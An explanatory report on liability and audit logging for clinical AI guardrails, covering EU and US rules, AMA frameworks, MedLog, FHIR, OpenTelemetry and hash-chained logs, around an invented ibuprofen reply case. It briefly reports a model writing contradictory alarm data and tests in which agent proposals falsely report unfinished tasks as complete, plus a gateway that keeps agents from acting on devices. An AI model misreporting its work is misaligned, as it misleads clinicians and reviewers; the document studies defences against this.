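Few countries have settled who is responsible when clinical AI contributes to an injury. In a World Health Organization survey of its European region, released in November 2025, only four countries reported having liability standards for AI errors, according to Becker's Hospital Review. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) partly addresses the problem. According to Cognizant, companies that embed AI in medical devices, apps or patient support programs are liable as manufacturers under the directive.

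Patients who sue could struggle to get information about a product's inner workings, propose a reasonable alternative design, or prove that the AI caused the harm, according to Glenn Cohen of Harvard Law School, as reported by Medical Brief. The defendants may also blame each other. After the ibuprofen reply, the vendor could blame the hospital's search settings, the hospital could blame the clinician who pressed "send", and the clinician could blame a screen that did not show the eGFR.

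Contracts can shift the cost again through an indemnification clause, in which one party agrees to cover certain losses of the other. A hospital that signs such a clause in a vendor's favor could have to pay for a defect in the vendor's filter that the hospital may have had no way to detect.

The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents US physicians, published a framework on liability for clinical AI on 29 October 2026. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the framework divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems and challenges vendors' indemnification clauses. *Clinical AI's Liability Question Is Really an Access Question* (Balonis, 2026) explains that health systems would answer for how they select, implement, govern and monitor AI. Physicians would answer for the judgment they can meaningfully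 exercise, and their oversight could not make up for inadequate evidence or poor system design.

That last principle fits the results of the automation-bias trials. But the AMA has an interest in limiting its members' liability, and its framework is a policy position, not a law. The Federation of State Medical Boards, whose members license and discipline physicians, has put more emphasis on individual responsibility. KFF reports that its leaders have argued that physicians should remain accountable for their use of AI. In October the federation convened a group to draft nonbinding recommendations on AI that works with little or no direct physician supervision.

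A separate AMA framework, from 13 October, covers AI that performs clinical functions. According to Kallur's summary, *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, it assigns accountability according to each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. In the ibuprofen case, the clinician has the authority to stop the reply, and the hospital controls whether the filter can read the laboratory system. If the vendor knows that its search often skips kidney results, it may be the only party that does. By this test, a clinician who saw the eGFR and sent the reply anyway would bear far more of the blame than one whose screen didn't show the eGFR.

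On 9 November the AMA's delegates adopted a policy of seeking laws to protect physicians who choose not to use an AI tool or who decline its advice, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. The same policy would place liability for a defective product on the vendor, manufacturer or distributor rather than the physician. Protection for declining advice makes sense when an assistant recommends ibuprofen, but taken literally it could also cover a physician who dismisses a correct warning from an AI filter. Most of the red alerts that reviewers examined in the Kenyan trial were sound, so such a law would need to distinguish a reasoned override from a careless one.

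Logs affect how these principles apply in court. Becker's Hospital Review argues that neither a court nor an internal review can determine causation without knowing which version of the model ran, what it produced and what signs of uncertainty it showed. Balonis, security chief at the software company Kiteworks, warns that many hospital AI tools read patient records through a shared account that nobody can trace to a person. In the company's 2026 survey of 459 security, compliance and technology professionals, half could not produce a complete record of AI data access within one business day. The answers are self-reported, and Kiteworks has a commercial interest in the problem.

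### Binding rules and voluntary documents

The table gives the position in late November 2026.

| Rule or document | Status | Who must act | Effect on filters and records | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Law, but high-risk duties postponed | Deployers of high-risk systems | Human oversight, incident reports, automatic logs for at least six months | 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems; 2 August 2028 for medical devices |
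| US exclusion for decision support | Law in force | Developers who rely on it | A clinician can review the basis of each recommendation; no log period | Now |
| FDA guidance on the exclusion | Non-binding | Nobody | Explains how to support that review | Issued 29 January 2026 |
| California law on clinical judgment | Enacted in 2026 | Health facilities | Clinicians retain independent judgment | – |
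| State laws on AI in mental health | Enacted in at least five states | Those offering mental health care | A licensed human generally provides therapy | Most in effect; Rhode Island and California in January 2027 |
| AMA frameworks and policy | Voluntary | Nobody | Proposals on oversight and liability | October and November 2026 |
| State medical boards' recommendations | Not yet published | Nobody | Advice on AI with little supervision | Draft pending |

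### One harmful reply in two hospitals

Suppose a hospital in the EU sends the ibuprofen reply on 1 March 2029, and its assistant is a high-risk system in a medical device. Article 26 then applies. The hospital must have given a competent person the authority to stop the reply, and it must keep the assistant's automatic logs until at least 1 September. In November, the patient starts dialysis and a kidney specialist asks about painkillers. If the hospital concludes that the reply caused a serious incident, it must inform the vendor and the authorities immediately. But if it kept the logs for only the minimum period, it may have deleted the evidence in September. If the hospital had sent the reply in March 2027, the Article 26 duty to keep logs would not yet have applied.

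The same reply raises different questions for a hospital in California. If a clinician reviewed the draft, the vendor may claim that the assistant is not a device under the FDA's definition. The specific dose and the missing eGFR would both weaken that claim. The patient's lawyer could also ask whether the clinician had enough time and information to exercise independent judgment. If the log shows that the vendor's search missed a result the hospital had made available, the hospital has grounds to seek payment from the vendor, subject to the contract. If it shows that the hospital had switched off the filter's access to laboratory results to save money, the patient has evidence against the hospital.

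## What to record for each output

The law leaves the hospital and its vendor to decide most of what goes into each event record, the log entry for one use of a model.

*A global log for medical AI* proposes MedLog as the standard format for these records. Its developers based it on syslog, a format that computers use to report events to a central log. The version with four hospital pilots dates to 28 June 2026, according to *MedLog* (2026), a notice from Zitnik Lab, the Harvard research group that hosts the protocol.

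### MedLog's nine fields

Each MedLog record covers one call to a model and has nine fields:

1. The header has identifiers, timestamps and the version of MedLog.
2. The model field gives the exact model and version and refers to the model's documentation.
3. The user field names the program that called the model and, where possible, the person behind it.
4. The target is usually the patient whom the output concerns.
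5. The inputs are the prompt and instructions, or a reference to data too large to copy, such as a scan.
6. Internal artifacts are material from the steps in between, such as retrieved passages, confidence scores and written reasoning.
7. The outputs are what a patient or clinician sees.
8. The outcomes are what happened next, such as whether the patient received the suggested treatment.
9. User feedback consists of ratings and comments.

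MedLog's user field only has to name the calling program. That is not enough in a hospital where many tools share one account, the problem Balonis described. MedLog also allows a chain of callers, so the record can show that the portal software called the model on behalf of a particular patient. A hospital should require the whole chain to be recorded.

The outcome is the hardest field to fill. A patient may start dialysis months after the ibuprofen reply, perhaps at another hospital, and the reply may not be the cause. The MedLog paper suggests recording the strength of each link between a reply and an outcome, since a clinician's statement that the reply led to the harm is better evidence than the fact that the harm came after it.

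### How messages build a record

Software builds a MedLog record from a series of messages. Version 0.0.1 of Zitnik Lab's *MedLog API Specification* defines five types: the start of a model call, an artifact, content shown to a person, an outcome, and feedback. The start message contains the first five fields, so a record exists even if the model fails to answer. An outcome message can arrive much later. Each message is write-once, so a program can add to the record but not revise what it sent earlier. Protecting the stored messages from changes by an administrator requires an additional safeguard, such as a hash chain, in which each entry includes a fingerprint of the previous one.

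Three identifiers link the messages. Each message has its own event identifier, a run identifier that stays the same across every step of one run, and a parent identifier that gives the event it expands on. If the portal assistant writes a draft, a model judge rejects it and the assistant tries again, all three calls share a run identifier, and the second draft's parent identifier refers to the first draft. The specification requires only the event identifier, so the hospital should also require the run identifier, and a parent identifier for every message after the first. Otherwise the log may contain an outcome that can't be matched to a reply.

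Logging software can collect the messages at a gateway that all model calls pass through, which requires no change to the models. The gateway would capture both drafts of the knee reply but miss the kidney rule's result and the clinician's click, because neither is a model call. The filter and the portal have to send those messages.

The MedLog paper advises against making the model wait for the log, but a reply could then go out without a record if the logging software fails. Portal replies wait for a clinician anyway, so the hospital could keep the "send" button inactive until the record is saved.

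### Four pilots, one with a language model

The MedLog team tested the format in four places:

| Place | What the logged model did | Days | Patients | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bern, Switzerland | Predicted organ failure in intensive care | 114 | 212 | 223,840 |
| Ho Chi Minh City, Vietnam | Predicted severe tetanus from a wearable sensor | 289 | 15 | 3,406 |
| New York, US | Predicted missed appointments | 244 | 791,319 | 2,914,264 |
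| San Diego, US | Answered questions about sepsis care | 89 | 60 | 3,766 |

Only the San Diego pilot logged a language model. The other three logged predictive models, which calculate a probability from measurements and produce no text. None of the four tested a guardrail. The closest was a rule in Bern that withheld alarms during a patient's first hour in intensive care, but the paper gives no results for it.

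US hospitals must report on their treatment of severe sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each case takes 63 steps, which staff have traditionally completed by reading the chart. The University of California San Diego's health system put an automated version of this process into routine use in June 2025. It searches the patient's notes, has Llama 3.1 8B answer each question seven times per run, and uses the majority answer.

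The system needed the language model for 48 of the 60 patients and used it for 17 questions. It created one record per answer rather than one per vote. The total of 3,766 records is 538 times seven, which suggests 538 runs of seven answers each.

The researchers then measured agreement between the repeated answers as the share of pairs that matched. Seven answers make 21 pairs, so if six answers match and one differs, 15 pairs match and agreement is 71%. Mean agreement across all patients and questions was 95.4%. Every answer matched for 83.6% of the patient-question combinations, so the rest must have averaged about 72%, which is close to the agreement when one answer differs.

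Agreement was lower where the model had to interpret free text:

| Question | Mean agreement |
|---|---|
| Is the patient pregnant? | 100% |
| Did the patient refuse treatment? | 98.9% |
| Where did the patient go on discharge? | 98.9% |
| Is the patient in a clinical trial? | 98.8% |
| Had the patient already left the hospital? | 90.0% |
| Did the patient have severe sepsis? | 88.4% |
| Did the patient have an infection? | 86.4% |

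Both discharge questions concern the same event. Notes often state the destination outright, but to tell whether a patient has already left, the model has to distinguish a discharge from a move to another ward or a trip to a scanner. At least one answer to the second question differed for 36.6% of the patients.

The analysis measures agreement, not accuracy, but the questions that produced disagreement are the ones that most need a human check. A log of only the winning answers would not have shown which questions these were. For the same reason, a hospital whose filter takes a vote among several model judges should log each judge's vote.

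In the predictive pilot in Bern, the model's predicted risk of circulatory failure fell as the last blood test got older, from 0.18 when the result was under 2 hours old to 0.01 when it was over 22 hours old. The score fell even in patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours, so stale data alone could falsely reassure clinicians. The developers had looked for this effect before deployment and found it minor, but they had excluded cases with missing measurements. The researchers could detect it in the log because they had stored the age of each result. A filter with a kidney rule should store the age of the eGFR for the same reason.

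In New York, the model predicted that 31.7% of evening appointments would be missed, but the actual rate was 58.5%. Evening visits made up only 0.07% of the records, so the error hardly affected the overall figures. A hospital could check its filter's verdicts for similar errors in small groups, such as replies written at night.

All of these findings are patterns across many records. The paper reports no test of whether an outsider could use a single record to work out why a patient received a particular answer, which is the use that matters most after an injury. It also leaves the logging of generative systems and of agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, to future work.

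### What a guardrail adds to the record

MedLog has no field for a filter's decision. Most of what a guardrail produces fits somewhere in the format, but often in more than one place:

| Item | Where it fits in MedLog | What the hospital has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of the rule set, classifier, judge prompt and thresholds | Model field for a classifier or judge; artifacts for rules | Where to put a rule set, which is not a model |
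| Result of each check, with the facts it used | Artifacts | Whether to keep them in every record, since the field is optional |
| Text before and after repair | One record per draft, with a shared run identifier | Whether a repair continues the run or starts a new one |
| Verdict | Artifacts or outputs | Which of the two |
| What the user saw | Outputs | How to separate what the clinician saw from what the patient saw |
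| What the clinician did | Outcomes or feedback | Which of the two |

A model judge is a model, so each of its calls can have a full record with the draft as input. A rule gate is ordinary code and, strictly speaking, creates no record of its own. The simplest solution is to attach the gate's result, as an artifact, to the record of the draft it checked.

The verdict could go in the outputs field, because MedLog puts any score or triage level that sends a record to human review there. But that field is for content that people see, and patients never see the verdict. The hospital can record the verdict there or elsewhere, as long as it always uses the same place.

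A withheld draft is easier to lose. Because nobody saw it, it doesn't count as an output, so it can only be recorded in the optional artifacts field. Without that field, the record would contain the fixed message that replaced the draft but not the draft itself. For the withheld cases in the Duke study, the physician had only the fixed message.

"Each check's result" should cover every check that ran, including those that found nothing. Kube Agentic Networking's *0033 Observability*, a proposal for software that runs AI agents on clusters of servers, requires an entry only for the rule that decided the outcome. Entries for other rules are optional, though the proposal notes that they can help with audits. Recording only the deciding rule may be enough for a blocked draft. But when the filter allows a draft, often no single rule decided the outcome, and the log would not show whether the kidney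 rule had run. The proposal's entries also record only "allow" or "deny", so a clinical filter would need to add "repair" and "escalate".

A version number is useful only if the hospital can still find the rules it refers to. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a bank where, before the first output, a committee approves a model and its training data, and engineers then write the prompt templates, connect the data sources and define the guardrail policies. A hospital therefore needs a separate change log with the text of each rule set, who approved it and when it took effect. Each event record can then refer to this log. The audit record in *ClinGuard* similarly refers to the version of the clinical pathway in use.

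### The full record of one ibuprofen draft

In the invented record below, the filter includes the kidney rule, but the assistant writes "Nurofen", a brand of ibuprofen that is missing from the rule's list of names. The filter sends the first draft back because it contains a dose, and allows the second.

| MedLog field | First draft | Repaired draft |
|---|---|---|
| Header | Event 7f01, run 52c9, 10:14:07 | Event 7f02, run 52c9, parent 7f01, 10:14:15 |
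| Model | Assistant model, exact version | Same |
| User | Portal software, for the patient | Output filter, for the portal software |
| Target | Patient 40817 | Patient 40817 |
| Inputs | Patient's question; instructions, version 12 | First draft; instruction to remove the dose |
| Artifacts: retrieved text | Orthopedic note and medication list, no eGFR | Same |
| Artifacts: safety card | General education; nothing missing | Same |
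| Artifacts: filter versions | Rule set 3.4, drug-name list 1.9 | Same |
| Artifacts: checks | Patient identifier: match. Dose: found. Kidney rule: did not apply, no ibuprofen found, eGFR not fetched | Patient identifier: match. Dose: none. Kidney rule: did not apply, no ibuprofen found, eGFR not fetched |
| Artifacts: verdict | Repair | Allow |
| Artifacts: withheld text | "Take 400 mg of Nurofen up to three times a day." | – |
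| Outputs | None | "Many people with knee pain find Nurofen helpful." Clinician saw it at 10:20:31, patient at 10:21:40 |
| Outcomes | – | Clinician 2216 sent it unchanged at 10:20:53 without opening the kidney results. Nine weeks later: admission with kidney failure, linked by timing only |
| Feedback | – | None |

The row of checks shows that the kidney rule ran twice but failed to detect ibuprofen in a text that recommends Nurofen. If the record contained only the verdict, a reviewer couldn't tell whether the rule had missed the drug, read an old eGFR or never run. The withheld text also shows that the repair removed only the dose.

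When a check reads a laboratory value, the record should contain the value itself. The Bern pilot stored pointers to cells in the hospital's database, which saves space and keeps patient data in one place. But a pointer returns the cell's current value. If the laboratory later corrects an eGFR from 34 to 28, a reviewer who follows the pointer will wrongly conclude that the filter ignored a dangerous result. Copying the few numbers that determine a verdict takes almost no space.

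Stored values can also reveal a change in the laboratory. Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health system, monitors the inputs to a model that predicts hospital admissions. In mid-2023 it noticed that the results of one blood test had drifted, and traced the drift to a new testing kit its laboratory had adopted in March. The test had little weight in that model, so the effect on predictions was small. A similar drift in eGFR would push some patients across the kidney rule's threshold of 30.

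### Health-record audit logs and FHIR

Hospitals already keep audit logs of their electronic health records. These logs capture the time of each user's actions, such as opening a chart or a test result, but not the use of AI models. With only this log, a hospital can tell that a clinician sent a message at 10:20:53, but not that a model drafted it.

The audit log is still the best source for one entry in the table above, that the clinician did not open the kidney results. MedLog allows audit log data in its outcomes field. This data can show that someone opened a page, which the "send" click cannot, but not that they read it.

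FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources) is an HL7 standard for exchanging health data between systems. It divides the data into units called resources, such as a patient, a test result or a document. An AuditEvent resource records an event, such as a user opening a document, so it can carry audit-log entries in a form that other systems can read. A Provenance resource records where another resource came from.

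HL7's *AI Transparency on FHIR* explains how to use Provenance for data that an AI system wrote or influenced. The software first tags the resource AIAST ("Artificial Intelligence Asserted"), then creates a Provenance resource that records the model, the input and the output. In HL7's example of laboratory results that AI extracted from a PDF, the Provenance resource also includes when the event occurred, when it was recorded and a link to a policy. *ai use transparency in healthcare* (2025), a blog post about the guide's development, explains that someone who finds the tag can search for any Provenance resource that points to the tagged item. The guide is still in development, and its working build is marked as not an authorized publication.

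This would help a kidney specialist at another hospital who receives the patient's records and wants to know whether a person or a model wrote the advice about Nurofen. The tag alone would not show that, because it covers any influence by any kind of AI, whether the model wrote the whole reply or corrected one word.

A more serious gap for a guardrail is that Provenance describes a resource, and a draft that the filter blocks may never become one. If the hospital relied on Provenance alone, it would have no record of the replies it withheld, so it could not count false alarms. The first draft in the table would also go unrecorded.

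### OpenTelemetry

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that standardizes the data programs emit about their own operation. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation from start to finish. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* lists what a span should contain when a program calls a generative model, including the provider, the settings, the number of tokens in and out, and any error. It has separate entries for the model requested and the model that produced the output. A hospital needs both, because a vendor may use one general name for a series of versions.

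Recording the prompt and the answer is optional, and the conventions warn that both are likely to contain sensitive information. With the default settings, the span for the knee reply might show that the model received 6,200 tokens and wrote 180, but not whether the prompt included the eGFR. A hospital can turn on recording of the text, or store it in an event separate from the trace. The list has no entry for the patient, the clinician or a filter's result.

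Some vendors have started to fill the last of these gaps. A Microsoft package creates a span for each guardrail evaluation, recording its target, the decision, the guardrail that made it and the policy. NVIDIA's *span reference* describes spans from an engine in its own guardrail library, which it labels experimental. The conventions may still change. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the project moved them to their own repository in June and had made no official release by 21 August. Existing tools should keep emitting the older version unless someone switches them, so each record also needs to include the version of the conventions.

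| Format | What it captures | What is missing if a hospital uses it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Health-record audit log | Which user opened or changed what, and when | Every model call |
| FHIR AuditEvent | The same kind of event, in a form other systems can read | The model's input and the reasons for a verdict |
| FHIR Provenance | The model, input and output behind a saved item | Withheld drafts, checks and verdicts |
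| OpenTelemetry | Models, settings, timing, errors; text if switched on | Patient, clinician, verdict and outcome |
| MedLog | One model call from input to outcome | A fixed place for guardrail decisions |

A hospital can use more than one of these. The MedLog paper proposes OpenTelemetry for collecting and transporting the messages and FHIR for linking them to patients and clinicians. For the portal assistant, the hospital could use MedLog's fields for the record, add the guardrail items in places it has specified in writing, and copy the clinician's actions from the audit log.

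### Compact records and full traces

MedLog can store either a compact record of the core fields or a full trace that adds the internal artifacts. The hospital decides in advance whether to keep a full trace always, for a random sample, when something looks risky, or more often during a pilot and after a major update. It can also keep summaries for years and delete the details sooner. A hospital with few resources can start by recording only the header, model and outputs.

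Keeping traces only for risky cases works badly for a filter. In the staffing example, the filter flags 585 of 10,000 daily outputs and misses 10 harmful ones. If the hospital keeps traces only for flagged outputs, it has 585 traces a day and none for the missed cases. Keeping traces for a random 5% of the unflagged outputs would add 471 a day and include a missed case about once every two days, which is enough to study misses over a year. But when the patient who took Nurofen arrives in the emergency department, the hospital has only a one-in-twenty chance of having kept the trace of that reply.

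The Vietnamese pilot had a similar limitation, because the software created a record only when the model's estimated probability of severe tetanus exceeded 50%. Researchers could therefore use the log to study false alarms, but not to count the patients whose decline the model missed. The MedLog paper warns that risk-triggered collection favors cases that someone already recognizes as unusual and can hide slow failures, including long-term automation bias.

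OpenTelemetry lists the entries that should be available when a span starts, so that software can decide whether to keep it: the operation, the provider, the requested model, and the server's address and port. The filter's verdict does not exist yet at that point, so a hospital that wants to keep every escalated case has to hold each trace until the filter has finished.

For an assistant that handles only text, sampling may not be worth the effort. A 100-kilobyte trace can hold about 20 pages of retrieved notes plus the drafts and checks. At 10,000 outputs a day, that comes to 1 gigabyte a day, or about 365 gigabytes a year, which fits on one ordinary disk. The MedLog paper estimates gigabytes to terabytes a day for a whole hospital. Sampling makes more sense for scans and sensor readings, which take far more space than text.

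Patient privacy is a stronger reason to limit text traces, because they contain long extracts from patients' charts. The hospital could reduce that exposure by deleting the retrieved passages after a set period, long enough for harm such as kidney failure to come to light. The check results, filter versions, verdict and both drafts need only a few kilobytes, so they can go in the compact record of every output.

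## Keeping the record unaltered and confidential

The record of the Nurofen reply could determine who pays for the patient's kidney failure, so someone at the hospital or the vendor may have a reason to change it. It also contains extracts from the patient's chart, which few people should be able to read. A hash chain makes later changes to a log visible, but makes private text in it harder to delete.

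### A chain of three entries

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint. SHA-256, a common one, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same fingerprint.

In a hash chain, the software computes each fingerprint from the entry's text and the fingerprint of the entry before it. Kao (2026), in *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows*, gives a rule equivalent to this one:

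*f*(*n*) = H(*f*(*n* − 1) ‖ entry *n*)

Here H is the hash function, ‖ means joining two texts, and *f*(0) is a row of zeros. The table applies the rule to the knee reply, with invented fingerprints of four characters:

| Entry | Text | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:14:07, first draft, dose found, repair | 0000 | a3f1 |
| 2 | 10:14:15, second draft, kidney rule did not apply, allow | a3f1 | 7c2e |
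| 3 | 10:20:53, clinician 2216 sent the reply unchanged | 7c2e | e958 |

Suppose someone changes entry 2 to "kidney rule passed, eGFR 74" after the patient's admission. A verifier then runs the two checks that *AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) describes for a small logging library of that name. For every entry, it recomputes the entry's fingerprint and compares it with the stored one, then compares the stored previous fingerprint with that of the entry before. Entry 1 passes. Entry 2 fails because its new text gives 5d90, but the stored fingerprint is 7c2e.

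A more careful forger would also replace the stored 7c2e with 5d90. Entry 2 would then pass, but entry 3 still contains 7c2e as its previous fingerprint, so verification fails there. Deleting entry 2 or inserting a false entry after it causes a similar mismatch. Nakrani made 2,000 random changes to test logs, split equally among edits, swaps, deletions and insertions, and AuditWeave detected all of them.

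A break in the chain does not show who made the change or what the entry used to contain. To recover the original text, the hospital needs another copy of the log.

### What the chain misses, and how an outside anchor helps

If someone deletes entry 3, the log no longer shows who sent the reply, but the verifier finds nothing wrong because entries 1 and 2 still form a valid chain. The two checks alone would miss deletions from the end of the log, which Nakrani does not report separately.

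Someone who controls the storage can also rewrite the whole log. After changing entry 2, they recompute its fingerprint and every later one. Hashing is fast, so this takes little effort. If the portal assistant writes 10,000 replies a day and each adds three entries, a year's log has about 11 million entries. At AuditWeave's slowest measured recording speed, a forger could rebuild it in about seven minutes.

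A digital signature makes log entries harder to rewrite. The logging software signs each entry with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A forger without the secret key cannot produce valid new entries, but an administrator with access to it can. Signatures also do not show whether someone has removed the last entries.

An outside anchor helps detect both deletion from the end of the log and replacement. At regular intervals, the hospital sends the number of entries and the latest fingerprint to a witness its staff do not control, such as a timestamping service or an external auditor. The log will be shorter than the recorded number if someone later removes entries that the anchor covers, and the fingerprint at that position will no longer match if someone rewrites them. Kao shows that producing two different logs with the same final fingerprint would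 require breaking the hash function. The witness receives no patient data.

The verifier must get the anchor from the witness, because a forger could change a copy stored in the hospital's log. Entries written since the last anchor, up to about 420 replies with hourly anchoring, could still be altered without detection. Kao suggests anchoring high-stakes events individually and routine ones in batches, which reduces the cost by a factor of 10 to 100. That figure comes from the experience of Kao's company, not a published measurement. For the knee reply, even daily anchoring would probably be enough, since the kidney failure came to light nine weeks later. But a clinician who noticed the mistake within minutes could still alter the entry before it was anchored.

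Anchoring cannot correct an entry that was false when the software wrote it. If the filter reads another patient's laboratory result and records "eGFR 74", the chain will preserve the error. The anchor shows that the entry existed by a certain time, so nobody could have invented it after learning of the injury. A reviewer has to check the entry against an independent source, such as the laboratory system, to find out whether it was true.

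### A gateway between AI agents and medical devices

An unaltered log can still contain a false entry. Gerlach and Fischer (2026), in *A Safety-Bounded SDC-to-MCP Gateway for Medical AI Agents*, describe software that lets AI agents read data from patient monitors and ventilators. In all three repetitions of one task, the model GPT-OSS 20B wrote that no alarm was active but set the field for an active alarm to "true". A log that kept only that field would record an alarm that never happened.

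An agent can also propose a new setting, such as the oxygen level on a ventilator, but the gateway never sends the command to the device. Gerlach and Fischer tested this limit with simulated devices, reading all twelve data resources and making seven tool calls. A counter recorded no attempt to operate a device, and the devices' states did not change. The gateway also ties each proposal to a version and fingerprint of the device's state, and it rejected a proposal based on an outdated version.

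In a small test of the audit log, the gateway wrote four chained records, and the intact chain passed verification. After the researchers changed the first record, the gateway detected the change and refused to add another. They used no outside anchor and acknowledge that the chain would not reveal the removal of its last records. The software also did not authenticate the person approving a proposal, so a false name would have entered the log unnoticed.

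A system that refuses to write to a damaged log protects the evidence but can stop the service. If the portal allows no reply without a saved record, someone who corrupts one old entry can shut down the assistant. The hospital needs a procedure for that case, such as preserving the damaged log, starting a new chain and having clinicians write replies themselves in the meantime.

### ClinGuard's ledger

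*ClinGuard*, from October 2026, applies a chained log to coordination tasks such as moving a patient from a hospital to a nursing facility. A language model agent proposes the next step. A separate checker, the sentinel, compares the proposal with a fixed copy of the patient's data and the hospital's rules, then approves, vetoes or escalates it, or returns it for revision. The proposing agent has no permission to carry out a step itself.

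For each decision, the sentinel adds an entry with sixteen fields to the ledger:

| Fields | What they establish |
|---|---|
| Identifiers of the case and the attempt, and the time | Which decision this was |
| Fingerprints of the patient data, the proposal, the sentinel's critique and the resulting action | What the two components worked with and produced |
| Verdict with reason codes, and versions of the policies and the clinical pathway | Which rules applied, and with what result |
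| Fingerprint of the sentinel's software | Which build produced the verdict |
| Pointer to the full decision record | Where to find the readable details |
| Previous fingerprint, signature and identifier of the signing key | The entry's place in the chain and the component that wrote it |
| Reference to the latest outside anchor | How far an outsider can confirm the log |

The fingerprint of the software matters because a version label can stay the same when the software changes. In the knee case, the filter used drug-name list 1.9, which did not include Nurofen. If someone adds Nurofen to the list after the injury and leaves the label at 1.9, a reviewer will conclude that the filter should have caught the drug. A fingerprint of the list would expose the change. Like a version number, a fingerprint is useful only if the hospital has kept the list or software it refers to.

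ClinGuard requires an outside witness for the latest fingerprint, write-once storage, and a read-only copy for the institution's oversight staff. It does not use a blockchain, which is a ledger that several parties maintain jointly. A blockchain can help when, for example, a hospital and an insurer share no administrator, but inside one hospital it would add cost without strengthening the evidence.

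The evaluation used synthetic patients and old hospital records on a single workstation. The ledger took 0.03 to 0.04 milliseconds to add an entry, whether the chain had 100 entries or 100,000. With 32 simultaneous users, the median time rose to 9.1 milliseconds, perhaps because requests had to wait for one another. Even so, ClinGuard's checks together took less than 1% of the transaction time, and the language model took nearly all the rest, about 27 seconds.

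The researchers also inserted five kinds of fault into proposals, such as an invented policy number, an outdated copy of the patient data, or an unfinished task reported as complete. The sentinel caught 91.1% of 1,000 faults in the synthetic set and 87.4% of 500 in the set from hospital records. It caught 99% to 100% of every kind except missing prerequisites. It caught fewer of those because the unaltered proposals already lacked a required document, so the check often could not tell the inserted fault from the existing one.

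These rates are weak evidence about natural errors, because the researchers derived the faults from the sentinel's own checks. The tests, which involved no patients, measured the ledger's speed but not its resistance to tampering, because the faults were in the proposals and not in the ledger.

### Deleting private text without breaking the chain

A hospital may have to delete a patient's text when its retention period ends. If the text is inside a chained entry, deleting it changes the entry's fingerprint, and the verifier cannot distinguish a lawful deletion from a cover-up.

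One solution is to put only a fingerprint of the text in the chain and store the text elsewhere. AuditWeave can record a document's fingerprint in place of its contents, and ClinGuard keeps the readable decision record outside the ledger. The hospital can then delete the text without altering the chain.

A fingerprint can still reveal short or predictable data. The knee patient's number, 40817, has only five digits. ClinGuard verified its chain at about 152,000 entries a second, and at that speed a computer could hash all 100,000 possible numbers in under a second and find the match. To prevent this, the software can join a long random value to the data before hashing, store that value with the text, and delete both together.

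The size of a record can also reveal something about the patient, since a large one may indicate a scan or a long clinical note. Kao's scheme avoids this by replacing every event with the same number of fixed-length fingerprints, usually eight to twelve, plus a signature. But nobody can read anything in such a record without the original event.

A hospital can erase a record's text by destroying its encryption key and leaving the encrypted text in place. The software encrypts each record's text with its own key, because destroying a single key for all patients would erase everyone's text. It then computes the chain from the encrypted version. Once the hospital destroys the key, nobody can read the text, but its fingerprint still matches and the chain verifies. This works only if the hospital destroys every copy of the key, including those in backups.

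*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a different kind of erasure for a system that authorizes AI agents' actions. The system clears the encrypted text from a log entry but keeps the row, and the chain stays intact. Because one master key protects the sensitive data, an old backup could still contain text that the key can decrypt. A hospital using this method would have to clear its backups too.

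Both methods leave the readable parts of the entry in place. An entry such as "patient 40817, self-harm check triggered" is sensitive even after the message has been erased. The hospital should therefore encrypt the patient's number and any revealing check results along with the text, or replace the number with a random code and keep the list of codes separately. It should also pause erasure for any reply under investigation.

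### Who can read which part

Role-based access means granting permissions according to a person's job. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* recommends defined permissions for auditors and records in a structured, searchable form. For the portal assistant, the hospital could divide the material among four stores:

| Store | Contents | Who has access |
|---|---|---|
| Ledger | Fingerprints, times, verdicts and versions | Safety reviewers and outside auditors can read it; only the logging software can add to it |
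| Text store | Encrypted questions, retrieved passages and drafts | Safety reviewers, for cases assigned to them |
| Key store | Keys for the text | Software that decrypts a record after an approved request; the privacy office can order a key destroyed |
| Outside witness | Entry counts and latest fingerprints | Anyone who verifies the log |

The administrators who maintain the text store should not have the decryption keys, so that they can copy or move the files without being able to read them. The hospital should also log each time someone opens a patient's text, because a safety reviewer, like anyone else with access, could look up a neighbor.

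Many incident reports can leave out the recorded text. ClinGuard's format for sharing safety events contains fingerprints, rule versions, reason codes and a short summary with as few patient details as possible. An outside body can use these reports to count similar events, and the hospital can find the full record if it needs to investigate one.

### What a reviewer loses when only fingerprints remain

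A reviewer can use a fingerprint to confirm that a text is the original, but only if someone still has the text. If the patient kept a copy of the Nurofen reply, the reviewer can hash it and compare the result with the fingerprint in the log. Even one extra space in the copy would cause a mismatch.

Without the retrieved passages, the reviewer cannot tell whether the assistant received the eGFR. Searching the patient's chart again may not return the same passages, because staff may have corrected a note or the search software may have changed. The reviewer also cannot search old drafts for "Nurofen" to find other patients who received the same advice. That may be the greatest loss, since those patients could still be taking the drug.

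*Audit Trails* describes an invented case in which a health system investigates delayed follow-up after clinicians used an assistant to draft visit notes. The investigators need to know how often clinicians accepted drafts with minimal edits. Comparing the fingerprints of the draft and the final note shows whether the clinician changed anything, but not whether they corrected a comma or rewrote the whole plan. A hospital that intends to delete the text should first calculate and store the measures it will need, such as the share of words the clinician changed and the names of any drugs in the reply.

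### When an ordinary database is enough

Computing time is not a good reason to avoid a hash chain:

| System | Time to add one entry | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|
| AuditWeave | 0.022 to 0.039 ms | 1.21 seconds for 100,000 entries |
| ClinGuard, ledger alone | 0.032 to 0.039 ms | 0.66 seconds for 100,000 entries |
| Kao's fixed-size records, with signature | 0.028 ms | About 0.006 ms per record on 16 processor threads |

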